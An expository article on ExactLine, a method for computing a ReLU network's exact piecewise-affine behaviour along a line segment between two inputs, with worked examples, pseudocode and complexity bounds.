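# Exact analysis of neural networks along one-dimensional input lines

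## What does it mean to analyse a network on a line?

Exact analysis of a neural network along a line means computing its output at every point on the straight line segment between two chosen inputs, rather than only at sampled points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gave a general algorithm for this, called ExactLine. The algorithm works because many common networks compute functions made of many flat pieces that meet at their edges. This kind of analysis is part of neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about what a network does instead of testing it on examples.

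### Networks built from flat pieces

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the second holds a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's decision. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and in the simplest networks two kinds of layer alternate. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. An activation layer then applies a function separately to each resulting number, or neuron. A very popular activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns max(x, 0), so positive numbers pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, combine the two steps as xᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where x₀ is the input and Wᵢ and Bᵢ are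 the matrix and constant of the i-th affine layer.

A stack of affine layers is equivalent to a single layer, because an affine function of an affine function is still affine. ReLU prevents this collapse, but the resulting function is still piecewise affine. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the simple example max(0, 2x + 1). The output is zero up to x = −1/2 and then rises with slope 2, so the function has one kink and is straight everywhere else.

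The same thing happens with many neurons and many layers. At any given input, each neuron is either on (its ReLU passes the number through) or off (its ReLU returns zero). As long as no neuron changes state, each ReLU layer multiplies its input by a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, so the whole network is one affine function. A neuron in the first layer switches where a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, crosses zero, and these points form a flat boundary. The boundaries cut the input space into flat-sided cells. Within one cell, the second layer also receives an affine function of the original input, so its neurons switch along flat boundaries too and cut the cell into smaller ones. *AffineLens* (2026) gives this argument as a proof by induction over the layers. With N neurons there are at most 2^N combinations of on and off, so the number of cells is finite.

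A network is piecewise-linear if its input space can be divided into finitely many polytopes (flat-sided convex sets, such as boxes, in any number of dimensions) and the network is affine on each. A linear region is a connected part of the input space on which the network is a single affine function. "Affine" would be more accurate than "linear" in both terms, since each piece has a constant as well as a slope, but "linear" is common in the literature.

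### What a verifier has to settle

Albarghouthi considers statements of the form "for any input in some set, the network produces an output with some property", where the set is called the input region. These are narrower than "this classifier recognises cats", which nobody can prove because there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture. One of his examples is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, which chooses the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, one's own speed is at least 1,145 and the other aircraft's speed is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. A single input in the region whose output lacks the required property is a counterexample and disproves the statement.

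Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A network is robust if small changes to an input don't change its decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define this locally, requiring every input within a distance ε of a given input x to receive x's correct label. These inputs form a ball if distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and a box if it is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = 0.1, the box has 784 dimensions, and each pixel can change independently by up to a tenth of the scale from black to white. The margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class, must stay above zero everywhere in the box.

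A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such statements. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they check an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the input region and possibly other points. If every point in the set has the required property, so does every real output. If some points lack it, they may all be points the network cannot produce on that region, in which case *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the violation a false alarm.

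A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey illustrates the slack. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its first output simplifies to ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 6, at (1, −1). A standard technique, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, gives an upper bound of 7. A verifier using only this bound could prove that the output never exceeds 7, but it would have to return "unknown" for 6.5, even though the output never exceeds 6.5 either.

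### The network on a segment

ExactLine analyses a network only on the line segment between two chosen inputs, Q and R. This input segment consists of all points Q + α(R − Q) with α from 0 to 1. The linear restriction of the network is the same network, with the same weights, but with its inputs limited to this segment. Only α varies, however many pixels Q and R have.

A straight segment from Q to R passes through a series of flat-sided cells, and the network is affine inside each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore represent the network's restriction to the segment by a list of points (P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ), ordered along the segment from P₁ = Q to Pₙ = R, such that the network is affine between each point and the next. These points are called breakpoints because the network may change from one affine function to another there, though Q and R are included only for convenience. The part of the segment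 between two successive breakpoints is called a piece.

A list can include points at which nothing changes and still be correct. Removing all such points leaves the smallest list, which is unique, as Sotoudeh and Thakur point out. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) count the pieces defined by this smallest list and use the number as an exact measure of how complicated a network is along a line.

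Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the idea with an invented network for loan applications. Its inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score and a premium on top of a baseline charge:

approval = ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3)

A twenty-year-old who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 at age thirty, so Q = (20, 30) and R = (30, 50). Along the segment, the inputs to the two ReLUs are −1 + 3α and 4 − 6α. The first crosses zero at α = 1/3 and the second at α = 2/3, which divides the segment into three pieces.

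| Breakpoint | α | Age | Income ($1,000) | Approval score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ = Q | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| P₂ | 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| P₃ | 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| P₄ = R | 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

Those four rows fully describe what the network does over the ten years. The premium falls steadily from the start and reaches zero when the applicant is 26 years and eight months old. The approval score stays at zero until the applicant is 23 years and four months old.

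Four rows are enough because affine functions preserve ratios along a line. On any one piece the network computes Mx + c for some matrix M and constant c. Let x lie a fraction t of the way from Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁, so that x = (1 − t)Pᵢ + tPᵢ₊₁. Then

Mx + c = (1 − t)(MPᵢ + c) + t(MPᵢ₊₁ + c),

since the weights 1 − t and t add up to one and the constant c can be split between the two brackets. The output therefore lies the same fraction t of the way between the outputs at the two breakpoints. At 25 the applicant is halfway along the middle piece, so the output is halfway between (0, 2) and (1, 0), which is (0.5, 1), and the two formulas give the same. Blending only the outputs at Q and R would have given (1, 2), twice too high on both counts, because the network is not affine across the whole decade.

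This also turns a proof about infinitely many inputs into a finite check. Each output changes at a constant rate on a piece, so its largest and smallest values are at the ends. If the premium is at most 4 at all four breakpoints, it is at most 4 throughout. In a classifier, the difference between any two classes' scores is affine on each piece, so if one class scores higher than another at both ends of a piece, it scores higher everywhere in between. If it scores higher at one end and lower at the other, solving a linear equation gives the exact point where the two scores are equal. For properties of this kind, a verifier that has the exact list is sound and complete on the segment, apart from rounding error.

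### Giving up dimensions

In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed analysing networks on lines instead of full-dimensional input regions, on the ground that "dimensionality can be traded for significant gains in both precision and efficiency". The verifiers they compared their method with worked on full-dimensional regions and had to choose between precision and speed. Some were exact but needed exponential time, while others ran fast by using over-approximations. Ren and colleagues still divide current methods in a similar way, into constraint solvers that aim at exact bounds within a time limit and approximate methods that give up precision for efficiency, then recover some of it by splitting the problem into parts.

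*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a running-time bound that helps explain why the number of input dimensions matters so much. Verifiers that list the linear regions and check each one take at most n^(hd) time, multiplied by a polynomial factor, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, h the number of ReLU layers and d the number of input dimensions. With two ReLU layers of 50 neurons and five input dimensions, n^(hd) is 50^10, or about 10^17. A network on a line has one input, α, so d = 1 and n^(hd) is only 2,500. These are worst cases and real networks usually do better, but faster code can't make up for extra input dimensions because d is in the exponent.

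In exchange for exactness, the analysis covers only the chosen line. In the toy network with the true maximum of 6, consider the diagonal of the input square from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Along it, x₁ + x₂ stays at zero while x₁ − x₂ runs from −2 to 2, so the first output is zero for the first half and then rises linearly to 6. This proves the bound of 6.5, which could not be proved by over-approximation, but only for the diagonal. Qi and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem about lines does not directly imply what they observe in more dimensions.

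The NeurIPS meta-review of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mentions concerns about the significance of the approach, but recommends acceptance for its potential in future work on large networks. The approach's usefulness depends largely on whether people have questions that concern a line.

### Questions that already concern a line

Some input lines clearly describe real situations. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have trained networks to produce its advice, which is to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or to do nothing. The inputs include the distance to the intruding aircraft and the angle at which it appears. Varying only the distance gives a line of inputs that describes an intruder approaching along one bearing. A designer would want to know the distance at which the advice changes from a weak turn to a strong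 one, and whether it is about the same on both sides. The line must be straight in the network's input space. An aircraft that flies past on a straight track traces a curve through that space, because its distance and angle change together at varying rates.

The blends of two images also form a line. Mixing the images pixel by pixel in changing proportions moves the input straight from one to the other, with something like a double exposure in the middle. We can then ask where along the line the classifier's label changes, and how often. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined such blends between a test image and a copy with small alterations chosen to fool the classifier.

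Brightness is a less obvious case. Albarghouthi asks that an image "slightly brighter or darker" than a given one keep its label, and he formalises this as a box in which every pixel may change independently by up to 0.1. Nearly all of the box consists of speckled images, in which some pixels are brighter and others darker. Adding the same amount to every pixel moves the image along a single diagonal of the box, at least until some pixels reach pure black or white. The box is the stronger requirement, and a proof for it would also cover this line, but the line is closer to the question as he words it.

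In the case of a path from a blank image to a photograph, the line is part of the definition. Integrated gradients is a method for working out how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score. It starts from a baseline image x′, for instance an all-black one, and follows the straight path to the photograph x. For pixel i, with F as the network's score, it computes

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

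which is the pixel's total change multiplied by the average sensitivity of the score to that pixel along the path. Points off the path play no part in it, so an analysis of the full-dimensional space would bring more work and the same number. The outputs at the breakpoints are not quite enough here, because they fix only the rate of change along the line and the formula needs the sensitivity to each pixel separately. But in a ReLU network no neuron switches between the breakpoints that ExactLine computes, so all those sensitivities are constant on each piece, and one gradient per piece gives the integral exactly.

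## How are all the breakpoints on the line found?

ExactLine finds the breakpoints by following the input segment through the network one layer at a time. This avoids listing every combination of on and off neurons and checking whether the segment passes through the cell of the input space that belongs to each. A network with 300 neurons allows up to 2^300 combinations, and a single segment misses nearly all of those cells. The first difficulty that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) list in *SyReNN*, a paper on their later software tool, is finding the cells that meet the chosen inputs without going through all the others.

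### A single layer

Affine layers add no breakpoints, because they map a straight segment to another straight segment or to a single point. Affine layers include convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and batch normalisation, which in a trained network shifts and rescales each number by fixed amounts.

ReLU layers do add breakpoints. Let Qᵢ and Rᵢ be the values that neuron i receives at the two ends of the segment. In between, it receives Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so it changes sign at most once. Setting it to zero gives

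α = −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

This formula applies to the infinite line through Q and R, so Sotoudeh and Thakur discard any ratio outside 0 to 1. They then add the two endpoints and sort the list. No neuron changes sign between successive points in the list, so the layer is affine between them.

In the loan example, the approval neuron's end values of −1 and 2 give α = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, and the premium neuron's end values of 4 and −2 give α = −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3. These four end values are enough to find both breakpoints without searching along the line.

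Two neurons can switch at the same place. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a network with one input x and the output ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which they analyse from x = −1 to x = 2. The inputs to the three neurons run from −2 to 1, from −1 to 2 and from 1 to −2, so the neurons switch at α = 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The last two both switch at x = 0, one turning on as the other turns off, so the three switches give only two breakpoints, x = 0 and x = 1.

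The list is valid for only one set of weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) changes a single weight in the same small network, so that its first neuron receives 2x − 1 instead of x − 1. The end values become −3 and 3, and the breakpoint moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Anyone who retrains a network has to compute its breakpoints again.

### From one layer to the next

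A ReLU layer usually bends the straight segment, so the formula above no longer applies to the whole path from Q to R. ExactLine instead treats each straight piece of the path as a new segment and applies the same method to it.

A one-input function from Sotoudeh and Thakur shows why the stretches need separate treatment:

y = ReLU(4 · ReLU(−3x − 1) + 2).

The inner ReLU switches at x = −1/3. The outer ReLU receives −12x − 2 to the left of that point and 2 to the right. The expression −12x − 2 is zero at x = −1/6, but this is not a breakpoint because −1/6 lies to the right of −1/3, where the expression no longer applies. The outer ReLU therefore never switches, and the function has a single breakpoint at x = −1/3.

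A breakpoint found in a later layer also has to be located on the original input segment. Let g be all the layers so far, and let Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ be the ends of a piece on which g is affine. The next layer receives the segment from g(Pᵢ) to g(Pᵢ₊₁). If it adds a breakpoint at a fraction t of the way along that segment, the corresponding input lies the same fraction t of the way from Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁, because affine functions preserve ratios along a line. The new breakpoint is therefore

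Pᵢ + t(Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ).

For each breakpoint, Sotoudeh and Thakur's program stores its ratio α along the original segment, the layer that introduced it, and its value after the layers applied so far. The ratio alone is enough to locate the breakpoint on the original segment. Running the layers backwards would take much more computation and is usually impossible, because a weight matrix rarely has an inverse.

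The method can be proved to work for any number of layers by composing them two at a time. The first function is affine on each of its pieces. The second divides the image of each piece into parts and is affine on each part. The composition is therefore affine on the corresponding parts of the input segment, which together cover the whole segment.

### A second layer for the loan network

Suppose the lender adds a second layer that combines the approval score h₁ and the premium h₂ into a single rating, ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 1). The first layer already divides the segment into three pieces, at α = 1/3 and α = 2/3. The new neuron's input, h₁ − h₂ + 1, is −3 at α = 0, −1 at 1/3, 2 at 2/3 and 3 at 1.

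On the first piece the value goes from −3 to −1, so the neuron stays off. On the last piece it goes from 2 to 3, so the neuron stays on. Only the middle piece contains a change of sign, from −1 to 2, and the formula gives t = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The new breakpoint lies a third of the way from α = 1/3 to α = 2/3, which is

α = 1/3 + (1/3)(1/3) = 4/9.

| α | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ + 1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
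| 0 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4/9 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rating stays at zero until α = 4/9, when the applicant is about 24 years and five months old. It then rises quickly to 2 at α = 2/3 and more slowly to 3 at the end.

A first-layer neuron can switch only once along the segment, but a second-layer neuron can switch once on each piece created by the first layer. The number of pieces can therefore grow with each layer, though in this example the second layer added only one breakpoint.

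### The algorithm in full

The steps above fit into a short procedure. It keeps an ordered list of points, each with its ratio α and its current value.

```
EXACTLINE(network, Q, R):
    points = [(0, Q), (1, R)]
    for each layer L in order:
        if L is not affine:
            new = [first entry of points]
            for each successive pair (a, u), (b, v) in points:
                for each t in CROSSINGS(L, u, v), smallest first:
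                    append (a + t(b − a), u + t(v − u)) to new
                append (b, v) to new
            points = new
        replace every value u in points by L(u)
    return points

CROSSINGS(L, u, v):
    result = empty set
    for each boundary N·x = c between regions of L:
        p = N·u − c
        q = N·v − c
        if p and q have opposite signs:
            add p / (p − q) to result
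    return result
```

The second routine covers more than ReLU. Here u and v are the values entering the layer at the two ends of a piece. The equation N·x = c defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. N is a list of weights, one for each number entering the layer, and c is a constant. For the i-th neuron of a ReLU layer, the boundary is xᵢ = 0, so p/(p − q) becomes the earlier formula, −uᵢ/(vᵢ − uᵢ).

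The same rule works for any layer that is affine within flat-sided cells, provided the hyperplanes separating the cells can be listed. Sotoudeh and Thakur justify it by noting that the cell containing a point depends only on which side of each hyperplane the point is on. If the two ends of a stretch are on the same side of a hyperplane, so is everything between them. Once the routine has cut the segment at every crossing, each remaining stretch therefore lies within one cell.

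Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, has the same boundaries as ReLU and therefore the same breakpoints. Hard tanh, which cuts off values below −1 and above 1, has two boundaries for each neuron. If a neuron's input runs from −3 to 2 along the line, it reaches −1 at t = 2/5 and 1 at t = 4/5, so the neuron adds two breakpoints. Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur's *SyReNN*, a longer version of the tool paper, describes software in which a user can add a new layer of this kind by supplying only the layer's function and its hyperplanes. A smooth activation function isn't made of linear pieces, so the method can't treat it exactly.

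### Max pooling

A max pooling (MaxPool) layer divides its input into groups of numbers, called windows, and returns the largest number in each. Image classifiers use it to shrink an image as it passes through the network. A window's output is affine as long as the same entry remains the largest.

The general rule would check every pair of entries, since the boundaries are where two entries are equal. A three-by-three-pixel window has 36 pairs. Many of the points where two entries are equal don't matter, because a third entry is larger there.

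Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by following the line. They start with the entry that is largest at Q, say entry m, and work out when each of the others would catch up with it. For entry i this happens at

α = (Qᵢ − Qₘ)/((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

They take the earliest ratio that is still ahead, record a breakpoint there, and set m to the entry that catches up at that point. They repeat this until no other entry catches up before R.

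In a window whose three entries run from (3, 2, 0) at Q to (0, 2, 3) at R, the first entry is the largest at the start. The second entry equals it at α = 1/3 and the third at α = 1/2, so the first breakpoint is at 1/3. The second entry is then the largest until the third overtakes it at α = 2/3, which is the second breakpoint. The general rule would also record the crossing at α = 1/2, where the first and third entries both equal 1.5, even though the output stays at 2 there.

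The published pseudocode considers only ratios strictly ahead of the current one, which can cause errors when two entries tie for largest and the program picks the one that rises more slowly. Suppose three entries run from (0, 0, −1) at α = 0 to (1, 2, 3) at α = 1. The second is the largest until the third overtakes it at α = 1/2. If the program starts with the first entry, it misses the switch to the second, because those two cross at α = 0. It then records a false breakpoint at α = 1/3, where the third entry overtakes the first, and misses the real one. Choosing the fastest-rising of the tied entries fixes this. The problem doesn't affect the experiments in the original paper, since none of the networks tested had a MaxPool layer.

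If a ReLU layer comes directly before or after MaxPool, one procedure can handle both. While the largest entry is negative, ReLU makes the output zero, so the procedure can skip changes in which entry is largest and avoid recording unnecessary breakpoints.

### Degenerate cases

The ReLU formula divides by Rᵢ − Qᵢ, which is zero if a neuron receives the same value at both ends of a segment. Such a neuron never switches along the segment, so it needs no breakpoint. Sotoudeh and colleagues avoid the division by cutting a segment only if its ends lie strictly on opposite sides of a hyperplane, as in the pseudocode above. If one end lies exactly on the hyperplane, the strict test adds no breakpoint, and none is needed because the switch happens at that end, which is already on the list.

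A whole piece can also collapse to a single point. In the two-layer loan network, every input from α = 0 to α = 4/9 gets a rating of zero. A third layer would receive the same number along this entire piece, so it could not add a breakpoint inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur assume in their theorem on composing layers that the earlier layers give different outputs at Q and R. The loan network meets this condition, with ratings of 0 and 3, but their formula would still divide by zero on the first piece. The condition has to hold for each piece separately. Their proof handles a collapsed piece by keeping its two ends and adding nothing between them.

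### Removing redundant points

The approval score begins to rise at α = 1/3, so a breakpoint was necessary there for the first layer. That breakpoint is redundant in the two-layer network because the rating is zero on both sides of it.

To test whether a breakpoint is redundant, we compare the network's output there with the value given by linear interpolation between its two neighbours. If they match, the network is affine across both pieces and we can remove the breakpoint. At α = 1/3, the neighbours are at 0 and 4/9 and both have a rating of 0, so the interpolated value is 0, which matches the actual rating. At α = 2/3, the neighbours are at 4/9 and 1, with ratings of 0 and 3. The point is two fifths of the way between them, so the interpolated value is 1.2, but the actual rating is 2 and we must keep the breakpoint. The smallest list for the rating is therefore 0, 4/9, 2/3 and 1.

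Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on real networks the algorithm usually produces the smallest list of breakpoints without any clean-up. They attribute this to the large number of dimensions. A neuron that switches normally affects many numbers in the next layer, and those effects would all cancel only by coincidence.

It is safer to keep the redundant points when computing integrated gradients. For example, the output of ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is zero everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the midpoint is redundant. But the gradient is (0, 0) in the first half and (1, −1) in the second, so the correct integrated gradients are 1 and −1. Removing the midpoint and using one gradient for the whole line would give either 0 and 0 or 2 and −2, depending on which half the gradient came from.

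### Deciding a property

Once we have the breakpoints, we can settle many properties by checking only those points. For example, we can check whether the rating stays below 2.5. The ratings at the breakpoints are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so R is a counterexample. On the last piece, the rating rises from 2 to 3 and reaches 2.5 halfway along, at α = 5/6, where the applicant is 28 years and four months old and earns about $46,700. The requirement holds before that point and fails from there on.

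More generally, a property may require the output to lie in some polytope. The outputs on each piece form a straight segment between the outputs at its two ends. A polytope is convex, so if it contains both ends of a segment, it contains the whole segment. If every breakpoint's output is in the polytope, so is every other output on the line.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur consider the line from a clear image of a handwritten digit to a foggy copy. Each point on the line is the same image with a different amount of fog. The network classifies an image correctly if the correct digit's score exceeds the other nine, which gives nine linear inequalities. A verifier can cover every amount of fog on the line by checking these inequalities at each breakpoint.

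Checking only the breakpoints is not enough when a requirement contains an "or". Suppose the rating must be either below 0.5 or above 1.5, perhaps because the lender wants no borderline cases. All four breakpoints satisfy this, with ratings of 0, 0, 2 and 3. But between α = 4/9 and α = 2/3 the rating is 9α − 4, which rises from 0 to 2 and crosses the forbidden range between α = 1/2 and α = 11/18. The requirement therefore fails for applicants aged between 25 and about 26 years and one month.

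Checking the ends was not enough because the allowed set has a gap in it. Solving for the places where the output enters and leaves the set works with or without a gap. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this approach to compute the weakest precondition, a term from program verification for the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Within each piece of the line, a linear inequality holds on one continuous stretch, which may be empty or the whole piece. A verifier can find these stretches exactly and combine them according to the "ands" and "ors" in the property.

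### Finding a decision boundary

A decision boundary is a point where two scores meet and the classifier's label changes. It need not be a breakpoint, which is a point where the scores bend.

The same 2019 paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur contains an invented network that predicts whether an insect can survive at a given spot. Its inputs are three coordinates, and it has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + 0.25x₂ + x₃ + 1)

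h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − 1)

h₄ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₃ − 5)

The score for "habitable" is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ + 2h₄, and the score for "uninhabitable" is −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + 1. The paper applies the network to a square plot of land at sea level, with x₃ = 0 and the other two coordinates between 0 and 3.

Suppose we walk diagonally across the plot from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0). The first three neurons switch at α = 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3, and the fourth stays off throughout.

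| α | Habitable | Uninhabitable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2/9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4/9 | 1.67 | 2.33 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The difference changes sign on only one piece, between α = 1/3 and α = 4/9. If the difference is d at the start of a piece and e at the end, it crosses zero a fraction t = d/(d − e) of the way along. Here t ≈ 0.25/(0.25 + 0.67), or exactly 3/11 without rounding, which gives α = 4/11. The label therefore changes once on the walk, at about (1.09, 1.09), where both scores equal 15/11.

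With two classes, one linear equation per piece is enough to find where the label changes, but with more classes, comparing only the top-scoring classes at the two ends can give the wrong answer. Suppose three classes have scores of (3, 2, 0) at one end of a piece and (0, 2, 3) at the other. The second class has the highest score from 1/3 to 2/3 of the way along, so the label changes at those two points. Comparing only the first and third classes would instead give a single change halfway along, where their scores are equal.

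These numbers are the same as in the MaxPool example, because finding the winning class is the same problem as finding the largest entry in a window. The MaxPool procedure therefore finds every change of label on a piece. The method's public code, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, includes a helper that computes exact decision boundaries, so users can get the label changes without handling the breakpoints directly.

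## How many pieces can one line be cut into?

ExactLine stores every breakpoint it finds and passes each one through all the remaining layers, so its running time and memory use depend mainly on the number of pieces. In the worst case, this number grows exponentially with the depth of the network, but it was far smaller in the trained networks described below.

### The upper bound

Suppose the line already has p pieces when it reaches a ReLU layer with d neurons. Each neuron switches at most once on each piece, so the d neurons together cut a piece in at most d places, leaving at most d + 1 smaller pieces. After the layer there are therefore at most (d + 1)p pieces. The line starts as a single piece, so l such layers produce at most

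(d + 1)^l

pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur give this bound as O(d^l), which treats the number of layers as fixed and ignores constant factors. If the layers have different widths, each contributes its own factor. The two-layer loan network has two neurons and then one, so the bound is 3 × 2 = 6 pieces, and ExactLine found four.

The same number of neurons can give very different bounds depending on how they are split into layers. With 300 neurons in one layer, a line has at most 301 pieces. With three layers of 100, the bound is about a million, and with six layers of 50, it is about 17.6 billion. For a fixed number of layers, the bound grows polynomially with width. With three layers, for example, doubling the width multiplies the bound by about eight. For a fixed width d, each additional layer multiplies the bound by d + 1, so the bound grows exponentially with depth.

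Max pooling also adds a cut wherever a different entry becomes the largest in its window. On a single piece, this can happen at most s − 1 times in a window of s numbers, so a layer with w windows cuts each piece in at most w(s − 1) places.

### A network that doubles the count with every layer

The bound could be too pessimistic to matter, but exponential growth really does occur. A standard example is the tent map, which needs only two neurons:

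T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The function's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, forming a tent. A second copy of the function can take this output as its input. It then produces one complete tent on the left half of the interval, where its input rises from 0 to 1, and another on the right half, where its input falls from 1 to 0. The result has four pieces, with breakpoints at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

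Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, each 1/1,024 wide, on which the output has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. In each copy, the ReLU(x) neuron adds no breakpoints because its input never goes below zero. The other neuron switches once in the first copy, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on, up to 512 times in the tenth, for a total of 1,023 breakpoints. A network with a single ReLU layer would need 1,023 neurons to make as many pieces, because each of its neurons can switch only once.

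*A Simple Geometric Proof for the Benefit of Depth in ReLU Networks* (Amrami and Goldberg, 2021) compares this kind of construction to cutting patterns out of folded paper. A layer folds the input space so that different parts coincide, and a later layer cuts them all at once. The tent map folds the line in half and stretches it back to its original length. After nine folds, 512 segments of the original line lie on top of one another, and the tenth copy of the map cuts them all with one neuron.

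With 30 copies, or 60 neurons, the line is cut into more than a billion pieces. If the network labels an input according to whether its output is above 1/2, the label changes once on every piece, so any algorithm that lists all the changes has to write down more than a billion entries.

### Hardness with a single input

A verifier often needs much less than the full list, and may only have to determine whether any point on the line violates a property. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, an October preprint, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1, four neurons in each layer and any number of layers. They prove that deciding whether some input gives an output that meets a given linear condition, such as being exactly zero,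 is NP-complete. Deciding whether every input meets such a condition is coNP-complete, the corresponding class for "for all" questions.

Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a line. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2^n choices. Bournez and colleagues write each choice as a single number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For three variables that are true, false and true, the number is

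1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

The network reads the digits one at a time and checks the clauses. With the digits 1 and 3, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2 and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network's output can change gradually across the gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and the output of a ReLU network can't jump.

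Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode a choice, but one of them might still meet the condition by accident. To prevent this, Bournez and colleagues add a subnetwork two neurons wide that applies the same piecewise-linear function n times. Its output is zero only very close to the 2^n valid numbers. As with the tent map, repeating a simple function lets a small network cut the line into exponentially many pieces.

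The case of one neuron per layer is easy because the output only rises or only falls along the line and has few pieces. The cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open for arbitrary inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) had already stated as a lemma that verification is NP-hard with a single input and a single output, though it did not focus on narrow networks.

This is consistent with the polynomial bound for networks of fixed depth, because the number of layers in the proof by Bournez and colleagues grows with the number of variables and clauses. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with many inputs, verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. But on a line, one hidden layer of d neurons gives at most d + 1 pieces, so a verifier can check them all.

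### The expected number of pieces

The tent map depends on very particular weights. If the peak of every tent is 0.9 instead of 1, ten copies make 628 pieces instead of 1,024. If the peak is below 1/2, the second copy never receives an input of 1/2, so its neuron never switches, and neither do any of the later ones. Ten copies then make two pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, tried something similar with a sawtooth network due to Matus Telgarsky, which makes 2^n teeth with 3n + 4 neurons. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to the weights and biases, removed most of the pieces. (A bias is the constant that an affine layer adds to a neuron's input.)

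They then asked how many pieces to expect if all the weights and biases are random, as they are before training. For a ReLU network, their answer is that the average number of pieces is roughly proportional to

length of the line × number of neurons.

Depth appears in the result only through the number of neurons. The result holds for any fixed curve in the input space, including straight lines.

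The reason is easiest to see for one neuron. Let z(x) be its input at a point x on the line, before the bias comes in, and let the neuron switch where z(x) equals some threshold b, which is the bias with its sign reversed. Over a very short stretch dx, z changes by |z′(x)|dx. The neuron switches there if b happens to lie in the small interval that z passes through, and the probability of this is |z′(x)|ρ(z(x))dx, where ρ is the probability density of b. Adding up these probabilities along the line and over all neurons gives

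expected breakpoints = Σ ∫ E[|z′(x)| · ρ(z(x)) · g(x)] dx,

where E is the average over the random weights and g(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x and 0 if other neurons block it.

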